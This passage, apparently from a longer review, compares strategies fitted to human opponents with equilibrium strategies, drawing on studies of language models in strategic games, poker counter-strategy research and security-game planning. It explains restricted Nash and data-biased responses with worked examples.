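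Most of the difference between the two one-round versions of the game came from the Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time when the game lasted exactly one round, and 100% of the time when the probability of continuing was zero. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either version. A strategy that worked against one of these models could therefore fail badly against another.

### Differences from game to game

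*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) surveys fifteen studies of language models in strategic games and finds that the models are usually fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to equilibrium. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In one bargaining game, models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to human behaviour.

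There are exceptions. Akata and colleagues found that models did poorly in games where the players must coordinate. In simulated auctions, GPT-4 made a common human error called the *winner's curse*, in which the winning bidder overpays because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item's value most. A bidding strategy that allows for this error in people might therefore also work against GPT-4.

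Teo argues that in well-known games, language models avoid human errors because they retrieve the textbook solution rather than work it out with limited effort, as people do. However, Zheng and colleagues found rigid habits in rock-paper-scissors, which is hard to reconcile with Teo's argument because the game is so well known.

The survey gives a useful overview, but it relies largely on abstracts, and two of its fifteen studies have no human data. Its summary also cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes as showing that models play closer to equilibrium in the beauty contest game. In that experiment, the models played far from equilibrium, while people moved towards it because of what they believed about the models.

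### Guessing what a machine will guess

In a *beauty contest*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, they average about 50, so the best guess in a large group is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and if they all guess 22, it is about 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero, but zero is a poor choice against people who stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

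In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-person version for a £3 prize. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who chose zero was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models.

The students always played the human version first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the human version was the first task, the difference in averages shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Students still chose zero about three times as often against the models, but that difference was not quite significant either.

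Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six explained that the models would be able to reason their way to it. Four others expected the models to cooperate by all choosing zero and splitting the prize. Both models chose 50. The students still won, because in a group of three, any number below 50 beats two players who both choose 50. But if one opponent chose 20 and the other 50, a player who chose zero would lose to the one who chose 20.

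The experiment suggests a problem for models of human play even when the opponents are human. If people play differently when they know they face a machine, records of games between people are an imperfect guide to how they will play against one.

Language models make a similar adjustment. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play the beauty contest 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents. The 21 models that Kim classified as clearly distinguishing between opponents had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against both "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Some models adjusted less sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had medians of 20, 9 and 7.5. In all three cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 and the small model GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0.

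Kim interprets the adjustment as a form of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned from text about this famous game that people usually guess well above zero, and that the models treat machine opponents as more rational. Kim also notes that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts, which the experiment did not vary.

The models never played against anyone, but we can roughly check their guesses. In a large group that averaged 29, as Barak and Costa-Gomes's students did, the target would be about 19, so a guess of 20 would be very close. The models were less accurate about each other because they overestimated how rational other machines would be. If all 28 had played one round together, each choosing its median guess for AI opponents, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5, and the 13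 models that chose zero would have lost.

Describing a model's opponent differently can also change how much the model cooperates. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested this with a *public goods game*, in which two players each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 to that player, but the two earn the most in total if both contribute everything. The researchers told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or a copy of themselves, although the opponent was always a different model. The study did not include a human opponent for comparison.

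When both players were instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each contributed about 3 points more per round if they were told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, telling them this lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points and Claude's by 0.4. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and stopped asking the models for their reasoning, most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction.

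## What a fitted strategy loses when the opponent changes

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much a fitted strategy can lose when the opponent changes. Suppose a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and a model of human play predicts rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The best response is to play paper every time. It beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter, so it earns 0.25 a round on average.

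Against any opponent, always playing paper earns the opponent's share of rock minus the opponent's share of scissors. The policy earns 0.10 against a new opponent with a milder version of the habit, who plays 40% rock and 30% scissors. It earns nothing against a machine that plays all three moves equally often, and it loses 0.25 to one that favours scissors as strongly as the human model favours rock. It loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

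Becoming that last opponent takes very little skill. Even the simplest opponent model that Wang and colleagues found, which only counts how often each move has come up, would soon detect a player who always plays paper.

A more cautious player could play paper a fraction q of the time and otherwise choose uniformly at random. This earns 0.25q from the human model and loses q to an opponent who always plays scissors. As in matching pennies, mixing lowers the stakes but doesn't improve the odds. If a share w of opponents behave like the human model and the rest answer with scissors, the average result is

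q [0.25w − (1 − w)],

which is positive only if w is above 80%, whatever the value of q.

A better compromise is to choose paper two thirds of the time, rock one third and scissors never. This earns about 0.17 against the human model and can lose at most 0.33, while a simple mixture that earns as much can lose 0.67. Dropping scissors makes sense because it does badly against people who favour rock, and the occasional rock protects against an opponent who has switched to scissors. Johanson and colleagues designed *restricted Nash responses* to find such compromises in poker, after measuring how badly pure best responses do against the wrong opponent.

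### Poker programs against the wrong opponent

Their game was two-player limit hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages of three, one and one. The players bet before the first shared cards and again after each stage. A player can give up the pot (fold), match the other player's bet (call), or raise by a fixed amount. If nobody folds, the player who can make the better five-card hand wins the pot.

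Johanson and colleagues measured winnings in *millibets* per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, the fixed bet size in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand in compulsory bets. Luck matters so much that a player who is better by 10 millibets a hand would typically need over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

The full game has nearly 10¹⁸ states, too many for an exact best response, so they used an approximation called *frequentist best response*:

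1. Record the target program over about five million hands against a trivial opponent that calls and raises equally often. This opponent never folds, so the target has to act in a wide range of situations.
2. Group hands of similar strength together, which shrinks the game to about 6.5 billion states.
3. For each simplified situation, count how often the target folded, called and raised, and use the proportions as a model of its policy. If it folded 700 times out of 1,000, the model folds 70% of the time. Where there are no observations, assume that the target calls.
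4. Compute the best response to this model in the simplified game, and use it in the real one.

They built responses to seven programs. Each response then played all seven, plus CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. Every player in this test was a program, and so was every target. The test therefore shows what happens when a fitted strategy meets the wrong opponent, but it doesn't include a strategy fitted to people. These are some of the results, in millibets per hand:

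| Strategy | vs PsOpti4 | vs PsOpti6 | vs A60 | vs S1239 | vs S1399 | vs CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −163 | −227 | −106 | −85 | −210 |
| Response to PsOpti6 | −79 | 330 | −68 | −36 | −23 | −97 |
| Response to A60 | −442 | −499 | 2170 | −359 | −305 | −620 |
| Response to S1239 | −20 | 105 | −89 | 106 | 91 | −87 |
| Response to S1399 | −43 | 38 | −48 | 75 | 118 | −109 |
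| CFR5 | 36 | 123 | 93 | 70 | 68 | 0 |

Each of the seven responses won more from its own target than any other strategy did, but together they lost 42 of their 49 matches against other programs, including all seven against CFR5. Johanson (2007) called the results against unintended opponents "horrible" in the slides for a talk, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*.

A60 was a failed attempt at an exploitative strategy. The counter-strategy fitted to it won 2,170 millibets a hand, nearly three times what it could win from an opponent who always folds. The same counter-strategy lost 620 to CFR5, not much better than folding every hand. Its average over all eight opponents, including A60, was a loss of 142.

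A program did not have to be strong to beat a response designed for a different opponent. A60 lost to CFR5 by 93, yet it beat all six responses designed for other programs, though nobody had designed it to exploit them. For example, a response to a program that folds too often would bluff constantly and lose money to any program that calls more, however badly that program plays otherwise.

Small changes in the opponent also reduced winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm, applied to the same simplified game, and differed only in how long it had run. The response fitted to S1239 won 106 against S1239, while the response fitted to S1399 won 75 against it, about 30% less. An update to a machine opponent could have a similar effect.

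The PsOpti6 results are more relevant to the difference between human and machine opponents. PsOpti6 was a later and weaker variant of PsOpti4, but Johanson and colleagues write that its weaknesses were thought to be less obvious to human players. The fitted program won 330 from it, compared with 137 from PsOpti4. This suggests, but does not show, that a program can easily find weaknesses in millions of recorded hands that people would struggle to notice. The test did not measure how well people did against either program.

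CFR5 played safe and lost to none of the seven targets, but it won only 93 from A60, less than a twentieth of what the fitted response won.

### Scheduling guards against imperfect attackers

Researchers have fitted strategies to people, and tested them on people, in *security games*. A typical problem is an airport with eight terminals and too few guards to cover them all. An attacker could learn a fixed schedule, so the defender randomises. An attacker who watches for long enough can still learn how often each terminal has a guard. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker responds to it.

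The first planning systems, including one called ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport, assumed a perfectly rational attacker who always picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tried more realistic models of people. The most successful used *quantal response*, in which an attacker usually makes good choices but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of attacking target i is

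P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ),

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, and the sum covers all the targets. The number λ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker approaches perfect rationality. Suppose there are two targets, one worth a point more than the other. An attacker with a λ of 0.55 picks the better one 63% of the time, and an attacker with a λ of 5 picks it 99% of the time.

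Yang and colleagues tested this with an online game in which three guards protect eight gates. Players saw the probability that each gate had a guard, the reward for opening it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught, then chose one gate. The researchers estimated λ at 0.55 from the choices of 80 people and at 0.76 from an earlier experiment's data. For each value, they searched for the guard probabilities that would earn the defender the most against an attacker with that λ.

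New players then faced these plans in seven versions of the game with different payoffs. In all seven, both fitted plans did significantly better than a plan that made the defender's worst outcome as good as possible. In six of the seven, they also did significantly better than the standard plan, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker.

On average, only about a third of players chose the gate that a perfectly rational attacker was assumed to choose. The standard plan handles such deviations badly because it sets the guard probabilities so that several gates are equally attractive to the attacker, and relies on the attacker choosing the one that is best for the defender. In the first version of the game, all eight gates were worth about 1.65 points to the attacker, but 36% of players chose gate 8, which had a guard only 7% of the time and was the worst gate for the defender.

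People seemed drawn to the least guarded gate. When Yang and colleagues added a term for this to the formula, the new plan did significantly better than the earlier fitted plans in two of four further versions, and about as well in the others. A machine attacker may not have this preference.

### What if the attacker is perfectly rational?

Yang and colleagues tested their plans only on people, but they published the payoffs, the guard probabilities and the players' choices, so we can calculate how a plan would do against a perfectly rational attacker. The table compares the defender's average score, on a scale from −10 to 10, under the plan fitted with a λ of 0.76 and under the standard plan. It covers four versions of the game that the researchers selected to represent different kinds of payoffs. The scores against people are based on the players' actual choices.

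| Version | Fitted plan, people | Fitted plan, rational attacker | Standard plan, people | Standard plan, rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.68 | −1.59 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 3.20 | −0.15 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.52 | −0.67 | 3.12 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 1.60 | −2.06 | 4.90 |

In all four versions, the fitted plan does better against the rational attacker than against people. This can't happen in the same way in poker, where a better reply by the opponent always costs the player money, but in a security game the two sides can value the same target differently. In version 1, the fitted plan makes gate 4 the attacker's best choice, and the defender loses only 1 point if an attack there succeeds. A perfectly rational attacker always attacks gate 4, while people sometimes choose gates where an attack does much more harm.

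The fitted plan earns 0.7 to 1.9 points more than the standard plan against people, but it would earn 2 to 3.3 points less against the rational attacker. If every attacker were either perfectly rational or like these players, the fitted plan would be the better choice when people made up more than about 53% of attackers in version 1 and about 78% in version 3.

Those figures are the best case for the standard plan, because the table assumes that a rational attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. In version 1, the standard plan scores 2.67 under that assumption. It would score about −0.84 against an attacker who chose at random among the eight equally attractive gates, and −4.02 against one who always chose whichever of those gates hurt the defender most. The fitted plan would still score 0.68 against either attacker, because it leaves them with a single best gate.

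A defender can try to break the tie by making the preferred gate slightly more attractive. This works if the attacker responds to tiny differences in payoff, but a machine with slightly inaccurate estimates might not. So replacing people with machines is not enough to make the standard plan better, unless the machines are very precise or make only mistakes that don't hurt the defender.

### When the human model is wrong about people

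A fitted strategy can also fail against people if its model describes them badly. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* tested quantal response much more widely, with 363 people and 104 sets of payoffs, and compared it with MATCH, a method that doesn't try to predict which mistakes people will make.

MATCH starts from the rational attacker's best choice and limits the defender's loss from any other choice according to how much worse that choice is for the attacker. In these experiments, if an attacker chose a gate worth half a point less than the best one, the defender's expected score could fall by no more than half a point.

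MATCH did significantly better than the quantal-response plan in two of the first four sets of payoffs, which came from Yang and colleagues' work, and the other two showed no significant difference. In the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and the quantal-response plan in 6. A statistical test rejected the quantal-response model's predictions of people's choices in 83 of the 100.

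MATCH might have won because λ was poorly estimated, since Pita and colleagues had used 0.75 throughout. They took 15 of the sets where MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. If one gate is worth one point more to the attacker than another, an attacker with the lowest value chooses between them almost at random, and one with the highest picks the better gate 80% of the time. Even with the separate estimates, MATCH was significantly better in 8 of the 15 sets, and neither method was significantly better in the other 7.

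The researchers chose those 15 from cases that MATCH had already won, so the retest is weak evidence of how often tailoring would help overall. But the wide range of estimates suggests that λ describes people in a particular game rather than people in general. A plan fitted to one set of payoffs may do badly on another, even if the attackers are the same people.

Nguyen, Pita and colleagues note that MATCH kept its advantage even when designers had a lot of data on human players, though better models of those players may reduce it. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes SUQR, a later version of quantal response. SUQR uses a different measure of a target's attractiveness, which predicts people's choices more accurately than expected payoff does.

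### Fitted to mistakes, tested against the worst case

*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) measured both the gain from fitting and the possible loss in zero-sum games. The opponents were simulated players that followed the quantal-response formula, not people.

A quantal opponent is harder to exploit than the fixed human model in rock-paper-scissors, because it reacts to the strategy it faces. If a program plays its most profitable action more often, the opponent loses more from the mistake being exploited, and so makes it less often. A best response to the opponent's current behaviour can therefore earn less than another strategy once the opponent has reacted. Milec and colleagues prove that in some games, a program fitted this way earns less than an equilibrium strategy even against the quantal opponent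 it was fitted to. Choosing a strategy that allows for the reaction avoids this, but they also prove that finding the best such strategy is computationally hard in games with many moves.

Their largest test used a small version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. It has almost 100 million possible sequences of play. These are the results for a strategy fitted in the short-sighted way and for one close to equilibrium:

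| Strategy | Exploitation of the quantal opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the quantal opponent | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Close to equilibrium | 1.191 | 0.115 |

Fitting nearly doubled the winnings but multiplied the worst-case loss by about 35. If every opponent were either the quantal player or the worst case, the fitted strategy would come out ahead only if at least 77% of them were quantal, close to the 80% in the rock-paper-scissors example. Most machines will do less damage than the worst case, so the fitted strategy would often be worthwhile with a smaller share of quantal opponents. But an opponent who can study a frozen program for long enough may come close to the worst case.

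The strategy close to equilibrium also won 1.191 from the quantal player without being fitted to it. Fitting therefore added 1.166, about half of the fitted strategy's total winnings.

### When fitting costs almost nothing

A newer simulation study, *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller loss. It examined where to place decoys in a computer network to catch intruders, and compared a plan fitted to a quantal attacker (λ = 2) with a standard plan for a perfectly rational attacker. The main test ran 18 kinds of simulated attacker against a simulated network of 16 devices with real software vulnerabilities.

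The fitted plan did better against 12 of the 18 opponents and effectively tied against two. The other four usually or always picked a single best target, and against them the fitted plan scored 0.12 to 0.24 points lower. Its score in most of these tests was around −78, so the difference was tiny.

One reason is that the two plans were nearly the same. A λ of 2 describes an attacker who rarely makes a serious mistake. If two targets are 3 points apart, this attacker picks the better one about 400 times as often as the worse. With Yang and colleagues' estimate of 0.76, the ratio is only about 10 to 1. Rahman and colleagues' fitted plan had few large errors to exploit, so its decoys went on almost the same devices as the standard plan's.

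Most of its advantage came from handling ties better. The network contained copies of the same systems, and the standard plan made five devices equally attractive and assumed the attacker would choose the one best for the defender. The standard plan lost about half a point as a result. When Rahman and colleagues rated the vulnerabilities with an older scoring system, the tied targets differed much more in how much the defender would lose if they were attacked, and the standard plan fell about 17 points short of its expected score.

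A more rational attacker was not always more dangerous. In a smaller network, the defender's best possible score was −51.19 against a partly rational attacker (λ = 0.5), but −48.94 against a perfectly rational one. The partly rational attacker was harder to steer towards a decoy or a less important device.

This plan was fitted to a general tendency to make small errors, which many people and machines may share. The poker responses were fitted to the detailed mistakes of one program, and even a very similar program did not fully share them. Strategies fitted to human habits, such as choosing the least guarded gate, probably fall between these extremes, because only some machines share those habits.

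## Limiting the loss when the opponent model may be wrong

The simplest protection against a wrong opponent model is not to use one. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average to any opponent, so its designer needn't know whether it will face a person or a machine. However, it may win less than a policy fitted to that opponent would. Other policies exploit a model of the opponent but limit the loss if the model is wrong. Most of the research on both approaches is about poker, and apart from a few matches with professionals, it tests programs against other programs.

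### Poker programs that beat professionals without studying them

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so programs can only approximate an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how their program Libratus did it:

1. Before the match, it played simulated hands against itself in a simplified game, which treated similar hands and similar bet sizes as identical. This produced a rough policy called the blueprint.
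2. During the match, from the third of the four betting rounds at the latest, it worked out a more detailed policy for the rest of the hand.
3. Overnight, it picked bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that the simplified game lacked, and computed responses to them.

Libratus used data on people only in its overnight work, mainly to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill. The new responses were meant to hold up against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm write that, "to a first approximation", Libratus did not try to exploit anyone because doing so could have made it exploitable.

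In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialise in the two-player game. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Professionals consider 50 thousandths per hand a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand.

Libratus also beat Baby Tartanian8, the leading earlier program, by 63, so its success did not depend on the opponents being human.

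Working out a new policy mid-hand can make a program easier to exploit if it is wrong about how the opponent has played so far. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. This assumption is an opponent model, and it is wrong if the opponent has played differently. Brown and Sandholm found that in one small version of poker the assumption cut exploitability from 91 to 6, but in a larger one it raised exploitability from 41 to 397.

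Libratus used a safer method. Before the detailed part of the hand begins, the imagined opponent can either enter it or take the payoff the blueprint would have given them with their cards. If the new policy makes some cards more profitable for the opponent than the blueprint did, the imagined opponent will enter with those cards, and the calculation will correct the policy. This method reduced exploitability in all three test games. In the game where the older method had raised it to 397, the safer method reduced it to 10.

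*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) took a similar approach. Its program learned to estimate the value of a hand from millions of randomly generated poker situations, without any human games, and it recomputed its policy before every action. It played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Only 11 of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands requested, and the program beat 10 of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals were not specialists in the two-player game.

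Pluribus, the six-player program trained by self-play, played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives its margin as 48. The standard error was 25, so this result is much less certain than the other two. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents either.

### Can a winning program still be exploited?

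A match measures how a program does against the opponents who took part, and they may never find its worst weakness. In limit hold'em, researchers can compute a program's exploitability directly, but the no-limit game is too large. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called *local best response*. It is an attacker that can look up how the program would play any hand:

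1. At the start, it treats every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities. If the program would make a certain bet with half of its strong hands and a tenth of its weak ones, the bet makes strong hands five times as likely relative to weak ones.
3. For each action of its own, it computes the average winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again.
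4. It takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose the attacker can bet b into a pot of P, with no bet to match. If f is the probability that the program folds, and w is the attacker's chance of winning when the program doesn't, the bet is worth

fP + (1 − f)[w(P + b) − (1 − w)b].

With a pot of 100, a bet of 100, f at 60% and w at 20%, this comes to 60 − 16 = 44. The attacker profits even with poor cards because the program folds too often.

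The attacker plays by the rules of poker, so the program can lose as much as the attacker wins, and it might lose more to a better attacker.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition against an attacker. All four lost over 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where they lost to stronger rivals by less than 20 on average. Slumbot had beaten Act1 but lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

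These programs had done well against machines rather than people. Claudico, another program that relied on a simplified game, lost to professionals by 91 in 2015. The test therefore shows that a program with a good match record can still lose badly in the worst case, but not that a program that beats professionals is this exploitable.

Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had been trained with only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. It was close to equilibrium in that restricted game, where even a perfect opponent could win just 90 from it. But it was far from equilibrium in real poker, and local best response won 2,403 from it when allowed to choose among dozens of bet sizes.

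These figures are more relevant to an attacker who has a copy of the program. They don't predict what a person or a typical machine would win, because an ordinary opponent can't look up the program's probabilities.

Later programs do better on this test. Local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 350. This is encouraging but not proof, because it also lost by 536 to the four-action program when it used only the four familiar actions, although a better attacker could have won 90. DeepStack's method does come with a theorem. If its value estimates are off by less than ε and it runs T rounds of calculation per decision, its exploitability is below

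k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers just a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

Slumbot has improved but remains easy to exploit. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) tested a newer version in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. Local best response won 1,388 from it, and their own stronger attack won 1,774, still more than twice what Slumbot would lose by folding every hand.

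### Responses with a limited worst case

A policy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε. Given a model of the opponent, σ_fix, an *ε-safe best response* is the policy that earns the most from the model without exceeding that limit:

max u₁(σ₁, σ_fix), over all σ₁ with ex(σ₁) ≤ ε,

where ex(σ₁) is the exploitability of σ₁. This is exactly what a cautious designer wants, but Johanson and colleagues note that the original method for computing it was practical only in tiny games.

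Their *restricted Nash response* reaches the same policies by another route. Imagine that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the program most. In a two-player zero-sum game, the best policy against this opponent maximises

p × exploitation − (1 − p) × exploitability,

where exploitation is measured against the model. If p is 0, the answer is an equilibrium policy, and if p is 1, it is an ordinary best response. The same algorithms that find equilibria can solve the modified game, and each poker response took less than a day on one processor.

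Johanson and colleagues prove that when p is above 0, a restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response, with ε equal to its own exploitability. If p is also below 1, this follows from the fact that the restricted Nash response maximizes the expression above. A policy that earned more against the model and was no more exploitable would score higher on that expression, so no such policy can exist.

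The expression also limits the risk. An equilibrium policy scores at least 0, so the restricted Nash response must too, which means that

exploitability ≤ exploitation × p / (1 − p).

With p at 0.5, the policy can't lose more to its worst opponent than it wins against the model. With p at 0.9, it might lose up to nine times what it wins against the model.

### Rock-paper-scissors again

The earlier human model played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Let "rock", "paper" and "scissors" stand for how often our own policy plays each move. It then earns 0.25 × (paper − scissors) from the model. An opponent who always plays scissors wins paper − rock from us, and one who always plays paper wins rock − scissors. Neither amount can exceed our exploitability, ε. Since

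paper − scissors = (paper − rock) + (rock − scissors) ≤ 2ε,

we can earn at most 0.5ε from the model.

To reach that maximum, we start by playing each move with probability 1/3, then shift probability from scissors to paper. Each unit of added risk increases earnings by half a unit until we no longer play scissors, at which point paper is at 2/3, rock is at 1/3 and ε is 1/3. After that, any extra paper has to replace rock. Moving an amount d from rock to paper earns another 0.25d but adds 2d to the risk, so each unit of added risk now increases earnings by only an eighth of a unit.

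The first shift is worthwhile if p × 1/2 is more than 1 − p, which means p above 2/3. The second requires p × 1/8 to be more than 1 − p, which means p above 8/9. The restricted Nash responses are therefore:

| Probability that the opponent follows the model | Response | Earned from the model | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
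| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

The threshold is 2/3 because above it, the model's habit alone produces rock in more than a third of all rounds, and the opponent can't hide that in the free rounds. If p is 0.6, the habit accounts for rock in only 30% of all rounds, so the opponent can use the free rounds to bring every move up to a third, leaving no overall pattern to exploit.

The middle policy, the compromise from the earlier example, earns twice as much against the opponent model as simple mixing does at the same risk.

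Suppose a designer believes that three quarters of opponents resemble the model and knows nothing about the others. The middle policy earns at least 0.04 a round on average, while always playing paper could lose 0.06. But this protection against the worst opponent lowers earnings if the others are machines that choose at random. In that case the middle policy would earn only 0.125 a round, while always playing paper would earn 0.19.

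### How much the protection costs in poker

Johanson and colleagues built restricted Nash responses to the same seven limit hold'em programs they had used for ordinary best responses. They chose p separately for each response so that its exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 millibets a hand. The table compares the new responses with CFR5, the program close to equilibrium.

| Target | Response's winnings from the target | CFR5's winnings from the target | Response's result against CFR5 |
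|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | 36 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 234 | 123 | −28 |
| A60 | 582 | 93 | −45 |
| A80 | 293 | 41 | −29 |
| S1239 | 111 | 70 | −20 |
| S1399 | 112 | 68 | −24 |
| S2298 | 31 | 17 | −11 |

The ordinary best response to A60 won 2,170 against it and lost 620 to CFR5. The restricted version gives up almost three quarters of those winnings and cuts the loss by more than 90%. For targets with smaller weaknesses, such as the three S programs, the restriction hardly reduced winnings.

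The new responses also performed better when the opponent changed slightly. The one fitted to S1399 won 105 from the very similar S1239, only 6 less than the response designed for S1239. Under the restriction, the responses seem to exploit mainly the weaknesses that related programs share.

Even so, the A60 response won an average of only 7 against the seven programs other than A60, whereas CFR5 won 51 (counting a match with itself as zero). A designer whose program seldom meets the target would do better with the equilibrium program. The S1239 response did better than the A60 response here, winning nearly as much as CFR5 from programs it wasn't fitted to.

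### When the model comes from limited data

All these responses relied on about five million recorded hands per target, far more than anyone is likely to have for a single person. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, examined what happens with less. Their target was a program similar to Orange, an overly aggressive player that was still close to equilibrium. They found three faults in restricted Nash responses:

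- **Overfitting.** As p rose, the responses won more from the model of the target but eventually did markedly worse against the target itself.
- **A need for many observations.** With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising p made a response both more exploitable and less profitable, so it did worse than an equilibrium policy.
- **Sensitivity to the source of the records.** The method worked with a million hands against Probe, the same never-folding opponent as in the earlier recordings. A million hands of the target playing itself were useless.

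The last fault came from the model's default assumption that the target calls in situations where there are no observations. The response learned to exploit this habit, even though no data supported it. Models of people may have a similar problem in situations that are rare in human play.

A single value of p expresses the same confidence in every part of the model. Johanson and Bowling's *data-biased response* instead sets the confidence separately for each situation I. The imagined opponent takes action a with probability

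C(I) × σ_fix(I, a) + (1 − C(I)) × σ₂(I, a),

where σ₂ is the opponent's free choice and C(I) depends on the number of observations, n. One version uses C(I) = C_max × n / (s + n), where C_max is the highest confidence allowed and s is a constant. With C_max and s both at 1, the confidence is 0 without any observations, 50% after one and 90% after nine. Where there is no data, the program prepares for the worst possible opponent, so the model needs no default.

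If C_max is 1, the formula works as if the designer had added s imaginary observations to the real ones in each situation and an enemy had chosen what they were. The response is the policy that does best when the enemy makes the most harmful choice.

In the tests, even without the default, a version that placed full confidence in the model after one observation overfitted, because a few observations can give very misleading frequencies. The versions that required ten observations or increased their confidence gradually did not overfit. A gradual version gained only a little from 100 or 1,000 hands, but with C_max below 1 it became only slightly more exploitable. It could also learn from hands that the target had played against itself, though it did better with the Probe data.

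All these results come from one target, which even a perfect response could beat by only 28 millibets a hand. They also address only errors caused by too little data. A million records of human play could make the program very confident in a model that is wrong about machines. To guard against that, the designer has to lower C_max.

### Games too large to solve

Restricted Nash and data-biased responses both require solving a whole game, at least in simplified form. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý combined restricted Nash responses with the kind of limited look-ahead that DeepStack uses. This was difficult because the usual safety checks work when a program only has to avoid making its policy worse, but a program that exploits an opponent model has to allow some extra exploitability and keep track of how much. In one small example, the true worst-case loss was 3, while two standard checks estimated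 it at 3.5 and 2.

Their solution keeps the earlier stages of the game in the calculation. It works for short games such as poker but becomes too slow for long ones such as Stratego. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, the exploitability of a response with p at 0.5 rarely reached a tenth of its winnings from the model, although the theoretical limit is the full amount.

This method still assumes that the opponent plays perfectly beyond the end of its look-ahead, so it misses later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so a player who hides the single ship there always wins. The older method didn't find this placement when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead.

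The 2025 method gives each player a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game and calculates how each strategy would do against each one on the other player's list. Where the calculation assumes that the opponent follows the model, it uses the model in place of the opponent's list. The program found the winning corner while looking one move ahead. It also found a similar weakness on a five-by-five board, where the game has over 10⁵⁰ possible histories.

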